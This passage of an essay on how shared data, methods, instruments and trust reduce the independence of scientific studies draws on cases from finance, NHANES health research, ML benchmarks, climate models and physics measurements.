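The figures for Regulation SHO are probably too harsh. Some early papers reported significance only with asterisks, so Heath and colleagues assigned each of those results the lowest t-statistic consistent with its asterisks, either 1.96 or 2.58. But the first paper had tested 28 outcomes, which put the starting threshold at 3.07, so no result coded this way could pass, however strong the original evidence.

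The thresholds in the table are also higher for later papers. A result with a t-statistic of 2.7 passes if it was among the first few and fails if it came later, though the data support it equally well either way. This kind of correction controls how many false positives a literature accumulates, but it does not measure how likely any single claim is to be true.

Heath and colleagues also tried ordering the outcomes by how directly the event should affect them. The totals were similar, but for the business combination laws, none of the outcomes that concern takeovers was significant even by the ordinary test. Researchers had found effects on wages, patents and plant closings, all of which were supposed to follow from a change in the threat of takeover. Managers may have reacted to a threat that never showed up in the takeover figures. But there is no evidence for the first step in the explanation,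 and that is a better reason to doubt the findings than a raised threshold.

Heath and colleagues, drawing on the economists Morck and Yeung, also describe a problem that natural experiments have and ordinary datasets lack. Suppose one researcher uses rainfall to study how farm income affects voting. The method works only if rain affects voting through farm income alone. If a second researcher shows that rain keeps people at home on polling day, the first result is in doubt. Each successful use of an event can therefore reveal another route by which it might have produced the earlier results. Heath and colleagues cite a count of 176 outcomes that researchers have studied using rainfall. They add that few papers on business combination laws or Regulation SHO try to reconcile their assumptions with what others have found.

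### Re-estimating 324 papers

Heath and colleagues worked from published t-statistics. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, reanalyzed the data for 324 papers on 13 natural experiments, including business combination laws and Regulation SHO. For each paper, AI agents rebuilt the dataset, or used the authors' files if they could find them, and tried to reproduce the main estimate. They then listed the choices the authors had faced, such as which firms to include and how to define the outcome, with a median of 26 choices per paper. Other agents and automatic scripts checked each step.

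An auditing agent excluded statistically invalid options. It then combined the remaining options for the four to eight most important choices in every possible way, which gave a median of 192 versions per analysis and 62,409 in total. The auditor had to settle the list of versions before any agent estimated one, so it could not select versions by their results.

The agents reproduced 128 of 305 main estimates, or 42%. An estimate counted as reproduced if the new result had the published sign, a p-value of 0.10 or less and a size close to the published one, usually within 25%. Gao and Xiao also calculated the share of versions that supported each claim, meaning the effect had the published sign and a p-value below 0.10. This share averaged 25%, with a median of 15%, and 23% of claims had no supporting version. The direction of the effect was more stable, and on average 68% of versions kept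 the published sign.

Sometimes a single choice determined the result. One paper studied a law that states had adopted at different times, and there are several accepted methods for estimating the effect of such a law. With one method, every version of the analysis supported the claim. With another, 81% did, and with a third, only 2% did. Gao and Xiao found a choice this influential in 50 of 306 claims. For 42% of the choices that most threatened a claim, the agents found no mention of the choice in the paper.

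None of these figures measures how many claims are true. A real effect can lose significance in a version of the analysis that adds noise. The agents also often failed to rebuild the authors' dataset exactly. Among the estimates they failed to reproduce and whose sample sizes could be compared, 87% had a sample size that was off by more than 1%. Claims could also look better than they are, because every version studies the same event, usually with the same firms and years. A claim that arose by chance in that sample could therefore hold up in most versions. Gao and Xiao measured robustness only to other analyses of the same data.

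Gao and Xiao found that claims about heavily reused experiments were no less robust on average. The number of papers per experiment ranged from 18 to 87, and every ten additional papers were associated with a rise of 0.2 percentage points in the share of versions that supported a claim (p = 0.90). Among papers on the same experiment, however, claims that followed more earlier papers were less robust. Every ten earlier papers were associated with a fall of 2.4 points in the share of versions that kept the published sign (p = 0.013). The share that supported the claim fell by 1.6 points, which was not statistically significant.

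Authors who returned to these experiments also made less robust claims. For each additional paper that a claim's authors had, on average, written on the experiments, the share of versions that supported the claim was 3.8 percentage points lower (p = 0.013). The direction of the effect and the rate of reproduction did not decline significantly.

These results conflict less than they seem to. The comparison between experiments covers only 12, with a margin of error of roughly three points either way, so it can't rule out a decline as large as the one within experiments. Cleaner experiments may also attract more papers, which would hide a harmful effect of reuse. Comparing papers on the same experiment avoids that problem, but papers later in the sequence are also more recent and may differ for other reasons. One plausible explanation for the decline is that researchers test the most direct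 effects first and less direct ones later. Gao and Xiao still found a decline after accounting for this and for the strength of the published result.

The decline is small and uncertain, however. The share of versions that keep the published sign would be about 5 percentage points lower for a paper with 20 earlier papers on its experiment, the median number, than for the first paper. Gao and Xiao also ran many tests on one set of claims. Their fullest model relates 15 characteristics to four measures of robustness, and about three of those 60 comparisons would be significant by chance if no characteristic mattered. By Heath and colleagues' reasoning, p-values around 0.01 are not strong evidence when so many tests are run. The findings on earlier papers and returning authors fit premise 2, but other researchers need to test them on other experiments.

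### A health survey that anyone can download

Reuse has grown much faster in health research. The US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) aims to interview and examine about 10,000 new people every two years, and free software can load its data directly into an analysis program. *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries* (Suchak, Aliu and colleagues, 2025) found 341 papers from the previous decade that each linked one predictor in the survey to one health condition. An average of four a year appeared from 2014 to 2021, followed by 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in 2024 up to 9 October.

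Depression was the most studied condition. Twenty-eight papers each reported that it was associated with another variable, such as dietary vitamin C or blood cadmium, and none corrected for the tests in the other papers. When Suchak and colleagues corrected for all 28 tests together, 13 associations remained significant. This correction may be too lenient because it leaves out unpublished tests.

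The p-values also give some reason for doubt. Thirteen of the 28 (46%) lie between 0.02 and 0.05. About 15% of significant results would fall in that range if every association were real and each study had an 80% chance of detecting it, compared with 60% if none were real. The 28 papers probably report a mix of real associations and false or very weak ones.

Many authors also used only some of the available years. Of 14 papers on one measure of inflammation, four used all the relevant data. One paper linked the measure to diabetes in data from 2003 to 2018, and another in data from 2017 to 2020, although the survey had data on diabetes from 1999 to 2020. Suchak and colleagues can't tell whether authors picked the years that gave the best result, but a researcher who can choose the years has many more chances of finding a significant result.

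Some of these papers are easy to mistake for replications. A follow-up, *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, identified 411 NHANES papers that studied the same pairing of exposure and outcome as at least one other paper. Their number rose from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers only doubled. Because the survey recruits new people each time, two papers on separate years would be a fair replication, though with the same questionnaires and measurements. But papers on overlapping years share some of their participants, and counting them as two confirmations is the mistake Wimsatt called illusory robustness.

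This kind of sharing doesn't require close collaboration, since strangers can download the same file. Suchak and colleagues suspect that paper mills, covert businesses that sell manuscripts, may account for some of the growth. If so, much of the trouble with NHANES comes from incentives to publish, which would remain even if researchers stopped working closely together.

### A few datasets for a whole field

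Machine learning researchers deliberately test competing models on the same dataset, known as a benchmark, and treat higher scores as progress. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, examined more than 26,000 papers on 133 tasks, such as recognizing faces or judging the sentiment of a text. They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if papers on a task use all its datasets equally and 1 if they all use the same one. After adjusting for the size and age of each task, they found that the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020. The median in 2020 was 0.60. Concentration grew more slowly in language tasks, and the direction of the trend there varied somewhat with the statistical model.

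Koch and colleagues also found that in most tasks, more than half of the papers used datasets that researchers had created for another task. A flaw in one popular dataset can therefore affect research on several problems at once. Most of the dominant datasets came from a few elite institutions.

Later studies also found strong concentration, though they measured different things. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) reports that the most popular 10% of language datasets were used in as many papers as all other language datasets combined. For vision datasets, the equivalent share was 5%. Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez (2025), in *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem*, calculated a Gini coefficient of 0.89 for influence over language model benchmarks, while the number of organizations producing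 models grew to more than 150. The coefficient is based on citations and software use and describes who creates influential benchmarks, so it can't show that the concentration Koch and colleagues measured has risen since 2020.

Concentration does less harm here than premise 2 might suggest, because most benchmark results are comparisons. If two models are scored on the same test, a wrongly labeled picture affects both scores. Suppose each score has an error with variance *v* and the two errors have correlation *r*. The variance of the difference between the scores is then 2*v*(1 − *r*), which falls as *r* rises. If *r* is 0.8, this variance is a fifth of what separate tests would give. Shared errors therefore make a comparison more precise, even though they weaken an average of several studies. This is one reason to agree with Cebrian and colleagues, who see concentrated benchmarks as a way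 for a growing field to coordinate, with drawbacks that include dependence on past choices.

The benefit doesn't extend to claims about how well models work outside the test. Koch and colleagues point out that a model can score well by exploiting a shortcut in the data. If every leading model uses the same shortcut, their ranking may be correct even though all their scores are misleading.

Researchers who test thousands of models on the same data should also end up favoring models that fit its chance features, which is the multiple-testing problem applied to benchmarks. This seems to have happened less than one might expect. *OpenML*, a review of research that used a platform for sharing datasets, mentions the risk but says its authors know of no documented case. Thompson and colleagues cite work that found signs of the problem in smaller datasets, so avoiding it may depend on large test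 sets.

### What other researchers can check

If authors keep their data to themselves, nobody else can check the analysis. Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) looked for the data behind 600 papers from 2009 to 2018 as part of SCORE, the program that produced the replication results described earlier. *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences* reports that they obtained data from authors for 146 papers, or 24%. The rate was 54% in political science and 3% in education.

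They then tried to reproduce the results of 145 papers, including some whose data they had to rebuild from the original sources. They reproduced 53% of the papers exactly and 72% at least approximately. The advantage of shared files was larger for exact matches than for exact and approximate matches combined. They exactly reproduced 75% of the papers with shared data and code, 43% of those with shared data alone, and 11% of those whose data they had to rebuild.

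When researchers rebuild a dataset and can't reproduce a result, the result may be wrong or the method may be incompletely described, and readers can't tell which without the original files. Journal policies, at least, are improving. According to the University of Stirling's *Landmark study shows data sharing key to reproducibility*, the share of journals in the sample that require authors to share data rose from 27% in 2018 to 52% in 2025.

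In the finance papers, researchers who studied the same event mostly built their own datasets and did not share them. Gao and Xiao found the original data or code for only 20 of 324 papers. Among claims of a definite effect, they reproduced 15 of 18 when they had data or code and 113 of 287 when they did not. Papers on the same event therefore depended on the same peculiarities of that event, and outsiders had little chance to check each analysis. More openness would let outsiders check the analyses without making the papers any more dependent on the event.

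Sharing data also lets other people analyze them differently. For *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, another part of SCORE, Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and their colleagues (2026) chose one claim from each of 100 studies and gave each study's data to at least five analysts, who worked separately. The 457 analysts produced 504 reanalyses. Of the effect sizes that could be compared, 34% were within 0.05 standard deviations of the original and 57% were within 0.20. The conclusions agreed more often: 74% of reanalyses supported the original claim, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite. But only 34 of the 100 claims were supported by every analyst who tested them.

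Analysts who rated their own expertise higher were no closer to the original results, so incompetence does not seem to explain the disagreements. The new effects tended to be smaller, with a median of 0.35 standard deviations compared with 0.43 in the original studies. The original authors may have favored analyses that gave large effects, or the reanalysts may have favored ones that gave small effects. Aczel and colleagues can't tell which, and some analysts may have wanted to produce a different answer. But the analysts had seen the published papers, which could have biased them toward the original methods. The sample also left out studies whose results the team had failed to reproduce.

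That exclusion helps explain why 74% of these reanalyses supported the original claim, while in Gao and Xiao's study an average of only 25% of versions did. Their average includes the many claims they could not reproduce. For the claims they did reproduce, the average was 41%. The human analysts also chose the one analysis they thought best, whereas the AI agents ran every combination of defensible options. An expert may reject many of those combinations for good reason, or because they follow the same habits as the original authors.

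Analysts who share data still make their own choices and mistakes, and having several analysts can average these out or expose them. Aczel and colleagues note that in earlier projects with several analysts, the differences between analysts could exceed the expected sampling error. If the error from the shared data and each analyst's own error were equally large, five analyses of one dataset would be worth about 1.7 independent studies. A second dataset would be better, but the extra analyses still have some value and need few resources.

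Adding more analysts cannot average out a flaw in how the laboratories ran the breathing study, but an analyst can discover the flaw if the data contain a trace of it. For example, if the exam records list the room where each student sat, an outsider with the file could notice that the breathing group had a room to itself. Without the file, an outsider would have to run a new experiment to discover the flaw.

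## Shared methods, models and instruments

Two laboratories can collect separate data and still make the same mistake because they run the same program, calibrate against the same standard or expect the same answer. These links are harder to trace than shared data, because papers rarely give the history of their code or the result the researchers hoped for. Climate scientists and physicists have still traced some of them.

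### Climate models with common ancestors

A climate model is a program that divides the atmosphere, oceans and land into cells and calculates how heat, air and water move between them. Most clouds are smaller than the cells, so modelers represent them with approximate formulas, which are the main reason models disagree about how much the planet will warm. Research centers around the world run their models through the same experiments for the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP). Researchers often average the results, giving every model the same weight.

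Many of these models share code, because centers borrow components from one another and some copy a whole model and develop it under a new name. An outsider may take such a copy for an independent model. In *Climate model genealogy*, Masson and Knutti (2011) showed that these ties are visible in the models' output. They measured how temperature or rainfall varied over space and time in each model's control run, in which nothing outside the climate system changes, and grouped similar models into a tree. Models from the same institution ended up close together, as did successive versions of a model and models with the same atmospheric component. Knutti, Masson and Gettelman (2013), in a second paper called *Climate model genealogy*, built a similar tree for CMIP5, the project's fifth phase. They suggested that shared code was one cause of the similarities, and that each center's preferred data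 and tests of quality might be another. Those preferences resemble the unwritten standards that Duede and Evans describe.

Two climate models may produce similar output because they share code or because both are close to the truth. In *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity*, Kuma, Bender and Jönsson (2022) therefore traced the code itself through publications and documentation. They covered 167 models, 114 of which took part in CMIP, and defined a family as the models whose atmospheric code descends from one ancestor. A later version of the paper, Kuma (2023), has 12 main families. The three largest supplied about 70% of the runs in CMIP6, up from 52% in CMIP5. These families are large partly because their code is accessible. Anyone can download the source code of one, and many European centers hold a license for another, so the number of descendants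 a model has is poor evidence of its accuracy.

Kuma and colleagues cite an analysis by Pennell and Reichler, who compared the errors of 24 older climate models and estimated that the models were equivalent to about eight independent ones. By the effective-number formula, this corresponds to an average correlation of only 0.09 between the models' errors. At that correlation, any number of similar models would be equivalent to fewer than 12 independent ones. The estimate comes from errors in simulating the observed climate, and errors in projections may be more or less correlated.

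Defects shared by climate models also make the range of their projections misleading. Jewson and Hawkins (2009), in *CMIP3 ensemble spread, model similarity, and climate prediction uncertainty*, argue that the true uncertainty is probably wider than the spread between models. If every model misrepresents the same kind of cloud, the projections may be similar but wrong.

### Reweighting the ensemble

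One remedy is to give each family of models the same total weight and divide it among the members. Kuma and colleagues tried this, along with a version that passes the weight down the family tree from the oldest ancestors. They applied both to climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The simple average sensitivity was 0.47°C higher in CMIP6 than in CMIP5, but weighting by the family tree reduced the gap to 0.06°C. Much of the apparent rise may have come from counting several related high-sensitivity models separately.

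The components of climate sensitivity complicate this result. Sensitivity depends on how much heat the extra carbon dioxide traps and on how strongly the planet sheds heat as it warms. In simple averages, both components differed between the generations in ways that made CMIP6 more sensitive. Reweighting enlarged both differences but reversed the one in heat loss, so their effects on sensitivity nearly canceled. It did bring the generations closer together on individual feedbacks, such as the effect of clouds, and cut the typical gap by 45%. Even this closer agreement does not prove that the weights are right, because newer models could differ from older ones for good reasons.

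Giving each institution equal weight made the typical gap in feedbacks larger, so a model's institution seems to be a poor guide to its independence. Ancestry is also an imperfect guide. In CMIP6, all six models descended from one British model were more sensitive than average, but the 17 models in the largest family were spread widely around the average. Two related models may have diverged so much that their remaining shared code hardly affects the result in question.

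The choice of models can affect a practical forecast. *Towards reliable projections of global mean surface temperature* (2021) gives a 72% chance that warming will pass 2°C in a moderate-emissions scenario, based on 13 selected models. With all 24 available models, several of which are variants of models already included, the chance rises to 85%. Some of that increase may come from new information in the added models rather than from double counting similar ones.

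Researchers still disagree about how to weight climate models. *Estimating Climate Sensitivity Using Bayesian Model Averaging for CMIP Models* (2026) describes schemes that reward accuracy on past climate, schemes that also reduce the weight of models with similar historical output, and one that does the same for models with similar projections. The last risks penalizing models that agree for the right reasons. The paper's own method weights models by how well they forecast observations held back from the fitting. This partly answers a complaint by Jewson and Hawkins that nobody had tested the models on data that modelers had not already used for tuning. But a model that reproduces the recent past well may still project change poorly. According to *ClimateBench v2.0* (2026), weights that account for both performance and dependence have shown promise for particular uses, but researchers have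 not agreed on how observations should constrain projections more broadly.

### What agreement between models shows

Philosophers have asked whether agreement between climate models is evidence at all. Pirtle, Meyer and Hamilton complained in 2010 that climate scientists often cited agreement as a reason for confidence without establishing how independent the models were. In 2011 the philosopher Wendy Parker examined several arguments for treating agreement as evidence and concluded that none worked for the models of the time. She thought agreement alone was not a reason to trust the projections much more, but she did not conclude that they were wrong.

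*Emergent constraints on climate sensitivities* (2020) suggests, as a partial reply, that models should be expected to have a lot in common where scientists understand the physics well. For example, two models that both conserve energy share a correct assumption. This is a better defense of the projections than of counting how many models agree, because confidence in the conservation of energy comes from tests outside climate modeling. The physics of clouds is less certain, so a formula that several models share could easily be wrong in all of them.

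The same review discusses a common test in which researchers look for a relationship, across many models, between something observable today and the warming each model projects. They then check whether the relationship also appears in the next generation of models. This check is weaker if centers have kept the old code, but stronger for results that depend on clouds, because many centers have rewritten their cloud formulas.

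In its most recent assessment, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change stopped estimating climate sensitivity from the average of the models and combined several kinds of evidence instead. This approach is closer to Perrin's argument for atoms, and Parker's objection is much weaker against it.

### Physical constants and the decision to stop

Researchers can share an error even when they share no equipment. *Escape from Zanzibar* (Isaac, 2022) describes a series of measurements of the speed of light. In 1935 Michelson, Pease and Pearson reported 299,774 kilometers per second from a rotating-mirror experiment. Three later measurements with a photoelectric method gave 299,771, 299,771 and 299,776. In 1942 the physicist Raymond Birge recommended 299,776, with an uncertainty of 4. The true value is about 299,792, four of Birge's standard deviations higher.

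Birge looked back in 1957 at eight results from six investigators who had used four completely different methods. The results agreed with one another about twice as well as their stated uncertainties implied, but all were too low by roughly the same amount. Unlike the possible faults in Perrin's methods, these errors probably had a common source, because the investigators knew what answer to expect. Birge suggested that an experimenter whose result is far from the accepted value looks for errors until the result comes close to it, and then stops.

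This can happen without dishonesty. Suppose the true value of a quantity is 100, but the accepted value is 90. A new instrument has one fault that adds 10 and another that subtracts 10, so it reads 100. The experimenter thinks this is too high and looks for a fault. Half the time, the experimenter first finds the fault that adds 10, corrects it, gets a reading of 90 and publishes. The other half of the time, the experimenter first finds the fault that subtracts 10. Correcting it raises the reading to 110, so the experimenter keeps looking, corrects the other fault and publishes 100. The average across many such laboratories would be 95, and adding more laboratories would not bring it closer to 100. Every correction was genuine, and the shared error came entirely from ending the search once the reading matched the accepted value.

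Part of the problem with the speed of light measurements was statistical. Birge had calculated the uncertainty of the 1935 result from only the observations he judged to be good. Isaac notes that if Birge had used the spread of all the observations, the uncertainty would have been 13.3 instead of 6, and the true value would have been less than one and a half standard deviations from the result.

Expectations can also come from a colleague's result. Jeng gives an example in *A selected history of expectation bias in physics*. In 1915, Einstein and de Haas measured a magnetic property of the electron, expecting a value of 1, and got 1.02. The correct value is about 2, and the physicist Samuel Barnett had independently obtained 2.0 and 2.3. After hearing of Einstein and de Haas's result, Barnett repeated his experiments and reported values between 1.1 and 1.4, which were closer to theirs but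 less accurate than his earlier ones.

### How common the pattern is

Henrion and Fischhoff (1986) studied the history of measurements of physical constants. Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999), in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise*, explain that Henrion and Fischhoff's index was the share of new results that fell more than 2.3 reported standard deviations from the old value. This share would be about 2% if the old uncertainties were right and errors were normally distributed, but Henrion and Fischhoff found between about 10% and 40%. They also plotted measurements of the speed of light by date, and Jeng describes how the values cluster for years and then jump to a new cluster, often many error bars away.

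Narrow error bars alone do not show that physicists were following one another, since each might have overlooked some sources of error. Better evidence comes from laboratories' measurements of the ratio between the theoretical unit of electrical resistance and the unit that the US National Bureau of Standards maintained, which everyone knew should be 1. Henrion and Fischhoff found that, given the stated uncertainties, there was only a 1 in 200 chance of the results clustering so closely around 1.

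Klein and Roodman, in *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*, looked for the pattern in four quantities from particle physics, including the lifetime of the neutron. They used a measure of scatter that should be about 83 if results vary around a value as much as their error bars imply. It was 131 around the average published before each measurement and 250 around the final value, so the results were closer to the earlier averages than to the final values. But Klein and Roodman chose the four quantities, and they point out that common techniques with an overlooked flaw could produce the same pattern. Which explanation is right matters a great deal for the remedy but makes little difference to premise 2, because both are shared errors.

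In a similar case from astronomy, *A Problem with the Clustering of Recent Measures of the Distance* (2007) examines published distances to the Large Magellanic Cloud, a nearby galaxy. These had been widely scattered, but from around 2002 they agreed more closely than expected from their stated errors. The change came soon after a team using the Hubble Space Telescope published an influential value, which suggests a bandwagon effect.

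If knowing the expected answer makes results agree, laboratories that do not know it should disagree more. In *Not Normal*, Bailey (2016) compared 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. His data included studies in which several laboratories measured the same thing, such as an archaeological sample, without knowing the expected value or one another's results. For each pair of measurements, he divided their difference by their combined uncertainty.

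| Measurements | Pairs that differ by more than 2 uncertainties | Pairs that differ by more than 5 uncertainties |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons between laboratories, expected value unknown | 35% | 12% |
| National standards laboratories only | 23% | 6.2% |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 3.3% |
| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% |
| Medicine | 18% | 2.0% |
| Expected if errors follow the normal curve | 4.6% | 0.00006% |

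The laboratories that did not know the answer disagreed most. Some were commercial and may have been less careful, but the national standards laboratories, which should be among the best in the world, also had more large disagreements than the nuclear and particle physicists. This fits Birge's explanation but does not prove it, because the groups measured different things and may have estimated their uncertainties differently. It still suggests that good agreement is weaker evidence than it looks in a field where everyone knows the accepted value.

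### Hiding the answer

Blind analysis hides part of the data or the result until the analysis is finished, so that researchers aren't tempted to stop when they reach the value they expect. In 1932 Frank Dunnington needed to know an angle in his apparatus to calculate a property of the electron. He asked his machinist to make it close to, but not exactly, 340 degrees, and didn't measure it until he had finished everything else. Modern teams more often have a computer add a secret number to the result. They correct errors and choose which data to keep while the number is in place, then remove it and publish the result, whatever it is.

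Blind analysis can change results substantially. William Fairbank's group had measured electric charges about a third of the electron's on small metal spheres, as free quarks would produce. Critics suspected that expectations had influenced the complicated calculations. Jeng reports that when the group recalculated with a secret offset, it got charges of 0.19 and 0.25 times the electron's charge, which matched neither quarks nor any other major theory.

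In the example of the two faults, a blind experimenter would have no reason to stop at one point rather than another. Even if experimenters stopped after one correction, they would publish 90 half the time and 110 the other half, so the results from many laboratories would average 100. Each result would be wrong, but the errors would no longer all be in the same direction. Isaac describes this as turning bias into noise, which more studies can average out.

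A team that published a measurement of the magnetism of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron, in 2021 blinded its analysis in two ways. Someone outside the team slightly altered the rate of the clock that timed the data, and six groups within the team each analyzed the data with a different secret offset. They removed the individual offsets only after every group had finished, and the clock's offset only after they had compared results and decided to publish. This let the groups work on the same experiment without steering toward one another's answers.

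According to Symmetry, blind analyses are now fairly standard in particle physics, but they are more complicated to design and take longer. They can also hide unexpected effects. One physicist told Klein and Roodman about focusing on removing background signals during a search for a rare decay and missing a large effect that had been visible from the first day. Klein and Roodman recommend leaving part of the data open for exploration in such cases. They also stress that blinding only addresses bias from the experimenter's expectations. It does not correct errors caused by a faulty instrument.

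### Two detectors on one accelerator

Particle physicists guard against instrument faults by building more than one detector. The Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, collides protons inside two general-purpose detectors, ATLAS and CMS. Separate teams designed the detectors differently, and each team analyzes its own data. In July 2012 both teams announced a new particle with a mass near 125 billion electronvolts, which turned out to be the long-predicted Higgs boson. Each team's signal was about five standard deviations above the expected background, the field's usual threshold for a discovery. If there were no new particle, chance would produce a signal at least that strong about once in 3.5 million tries.

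That figure accounts only for chance, and Bailey's table shows how often particle physicists' results differ by more than chance allows. A second detector helps because if a component in ATLAS is miscalibrated, there is no reason to expect a matching fault in CMS. Both teams also saw the particle decay in more than one way, including into two photons and into four lighter particles, so a mistake about photons could not explain all the evidence.

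In December 2015 both teams reported another excess of photon pairs, this time at about 750 GeV. The cautious CERN statement in Nikhef's *Update on ATLAS and CMS latest results* (2015) noted that the LHC's first run had shown no sizable excess. Theorists nonetheless wrote about 500 papers trying to explain it, according to *And so to bed for the 750 GeV bump* (Commissariat, 2016). By August 2016 the teams had far more data, and the excess had disappeared. Scientific American's *Hope for a New Particle Fizzles at the LHC* quotes the ATLAS spokesperson, Dave Charlton, who found it "a bit surprising" that the fluctuation had appeared in both instruments.

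The shared excess is less surprising given multiple testing, because the search covered a huge range of masses. Physics Today reports that some physicists made this point from the start. Suppose that each team can distinguish 50 masses and that chance produces a noticeable excess at any one of them one time in a hundred. The probability that both teams see an excess at a mass named beforehand is 1 in 10,000, but the probability that both see one at the same mass somewhere in the range is about 1 in 200. Over ten such searches, it is about 1 in 20. ATLAS and CMS recorded different collisions, so their chance errors were as independent as errors can be, which made a coincidence less likely but did not rule it out.

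The decision to emphasize the excess so heavily may have been less independent. A physicist writing in Science 2.0's *So, by now we all know it* points out that senior managers of the two experiments talk to each other when they have something to report, and compares this to the difference between blind and non-blind analysis. A team that hears of its rival's excess may give more prominence to a weak one of its own at the same mass, even though the data are still independent.

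More data from the same detectors mostly settled the matter. This was replication by the original teams with similar methods, which is a good check against chance. A different kind of test, of a sort the Higgs had passed, had already given reason for doubt. A particle that decayed into two photons should sometimes also have decayed into a photon and a Z boson, and CMS had found no excess of those pairs.

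Comparing results from ATLAS and CMS would not necessarily reveal a fault in the accelerator that serves them both. Bailey recounts that, for the first five years of the previous collider in the same tunnel, nobody realized that currents leaking from nearby electric railway lines were disturbing its magnets and affecting measurements of the Z boson's mass. Every detector on the ring shared the same beam energy, so adding another would not have exposed the problem. Physicists discovered it by monitoring the magnetic field more closely.

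### What common standards make visible

Shared methods also help scientists find errors. Climate modelers can compare their models only because CMIP gives everyone the same experiments. If each center had chosen its own rise in carbon dioxide, nobody could tell whether two projections differed because of the models or because of the scenarios. It would also be much harder to measure how much the models depend on one another. *ClimateBench v2.0* reports that CMIP6 models match observations better than their predecessors on most large-scale measures, though important errors remain, for example in regional rainfall. When a center improves a component that others use, the improvement can spread to their models, just as a mistake can.

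Common standards also helped correct the speed of light. During the Second World War, engineers who guided aircraft by radar found that the official value gave the wrong distances. After the war, Carl Aslakson compared radar distances with ground surveys, checked his equipment for other faults, and calculated that the two sets of distances would agree if the speed were 299,792.4 kilometers per second. He then learned that Mary Jane Camplair of the Army Map Service had done her own analysis of the discrepancy, which implied 299,792.3. Comparing radar with surveys could reveal the error only because both measured distance in the same units.

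Aslakson and Camplair both used the same radar system, and a fault in it could have misled them both, so their close agreement was mainly a check on the calculations. Erik Bergstrand provided stronger confirmation by timing flashes of light over several kilometers. In 1950 he published a value of 299,792.7 kilometers per second for the speed of light.

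## Trust among researchers and insular communities

Premise 3 is that sharing makes researchers trust one another more, so their confidence does not fall as their studies become less independent. Philosophers have made a strong case that science needs trust. There is much less evidence on whether trust leads researchers to count the same support twice, and most of it comes from experiments on people who are not researchers.

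### Why no one can check everything

In 1983, 99 physicists published a short paper on how often a beam of high-energy light produces charmed particles, which are rare and decay almost at once. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) describes the work, based on an account by one of the physicists, William Bugg. Preparing the equipment and collecting the data each took about 50 person-years. The team then split into five regional groups, which looked through more than two million pictures and measured 300,000 promising events to find 47 of the kind they wanted. Many of the physicists would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper.

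Hardwig concludes that a person can have good reasons to believe a claim without any evidence for it. A physicist who accepts a colleague's measurement of particles has evidence that the colleague is competent, but only the colleague has evidence about the particles. In a large project, one researcher relies on another, who relies on someone else. Hardwig thinks it follows that either people can know things without possessing the evidence, or only the team as a whole knows the result. In a second paper in 1991, he stressed that such knowledge depends on colleagues' honesty as well as their skill.

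Later philosophers asked when this kind of trust is reasonable. Elizabeth Fricker argued in 2006 that people may properly defer to a speaker they recognize as better placed to know. In 2013, Karen Frost-Arnold argued that scientists can't always rely on self-interest to keep their colleagues trustworthy. A junior scientist, for example, has little power to punish a senior one who exploits their shared work, so must trust the senior scientist's moral character. Mikkel Gerken argued in 2015 that how well a scientist must justify a result before passing it to a colleague depends on the context of their collaboration. None of these accounts makes closeness alone a good reason for confidence.

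Hardwig gives a reason to think that trust among scientists is fairly safe: peers will find out if someone is biased or dishonest. But he also notes that scientists don't repeat one another's experiments unless the result is important and something about it looks suspicious, so the safeguard depends on somebody having doubts. Park, in *Lessons from the loss of faith*, discusses a case in which co-authors failed to provide it. In 1999, a team at Berkeley announced a new chemical element, and investigators later concluded that one member, Victor Ninov, had fabricated the data. Park argues that Ninov's 14 co-authors certified the result by lending it their names. They had not checked his analysis against the raw data before publication, so the paper had fewer witnesses than a reader might have assumed from its 15 names.

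### Skills that pass from person to person

Researchers also depend on one another for tacit skills. The TEA laser, which Canadian researchers announced in 1970, makes powerful infrared pulses by sending an electric discharge through gas at ordinary air pressure. The sociologist Harry Collins followed British laboratories as they tried to copy it, and in 1975 he and the physicist R. G. Harrison wrote about building one. Talking to someone who knew about the laser but had never built one did not help. Every laboratory that succeeded had been in contact with a successful builder, and some failed even then.

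One important detail was that a wire had to be short. Collins later pointed out that a visitor to a working laboratory can pick up a habit like keeping the wire short without the visitor or the hosts realizing that it matters.

Collins's point also explains how shared errors can spread. A visitor who copies everything will copy the short wire in one laboratory and the quiet room in another. People building a laser soon notice a bad habit because the laser produces no beam. Laboratories that study slow breathing have no such test. They are likely to judge that newcomers have learned the procedure when the newcomers get the effect, and anyone who copies the quiet room will get it.

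### Counting the same evidence twice

*Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2013) tested whether people take into account that reports share a source. Participants estimated how many items were in an imaginary container and earned more for accurate answers. Four computers, A to D, each produced an estimate that was right on average but could be far off. One group saw all four estimates. The other saw A's estimate and three reports, which averaged A's estimate with B's, C's and D's respectively. Participants knew how the reports were calculated, so they could work out the original estimates.

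In one round, the computers' estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, so the second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. Someone who remembers that 10.5 is halfway between 12 and B's estimate can work out that B's estimate was 9. Doing the same for C and D recovers the original four estimates, which average 7.75. Someone who simply averages the numbers on the screen gets 9.88, because A's 12 has pulled up the other three. The true answer was 10, so this mistake helped in this round, but on average it makes the answer less accurate. Someone who averages the four reports thinks they are combining four independent estimates, but the result is only as accurate as an average of 2.3.

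Enke and Zimmermann scored each participant on a scale where 0 meant fully accounting for the shared source and 1 meant taking the reports at face value. The median was 0.68 among the 47 people who saw the averaged reports and 0.05 among the 47 who saw the original estimates. Tripling the payments made no difference, and people did not improve over ten rounds. In a competitive market where participants traded assets after receiving the same kind of information, prices were also too high or too low in the direction expected from neglecting the shared source.

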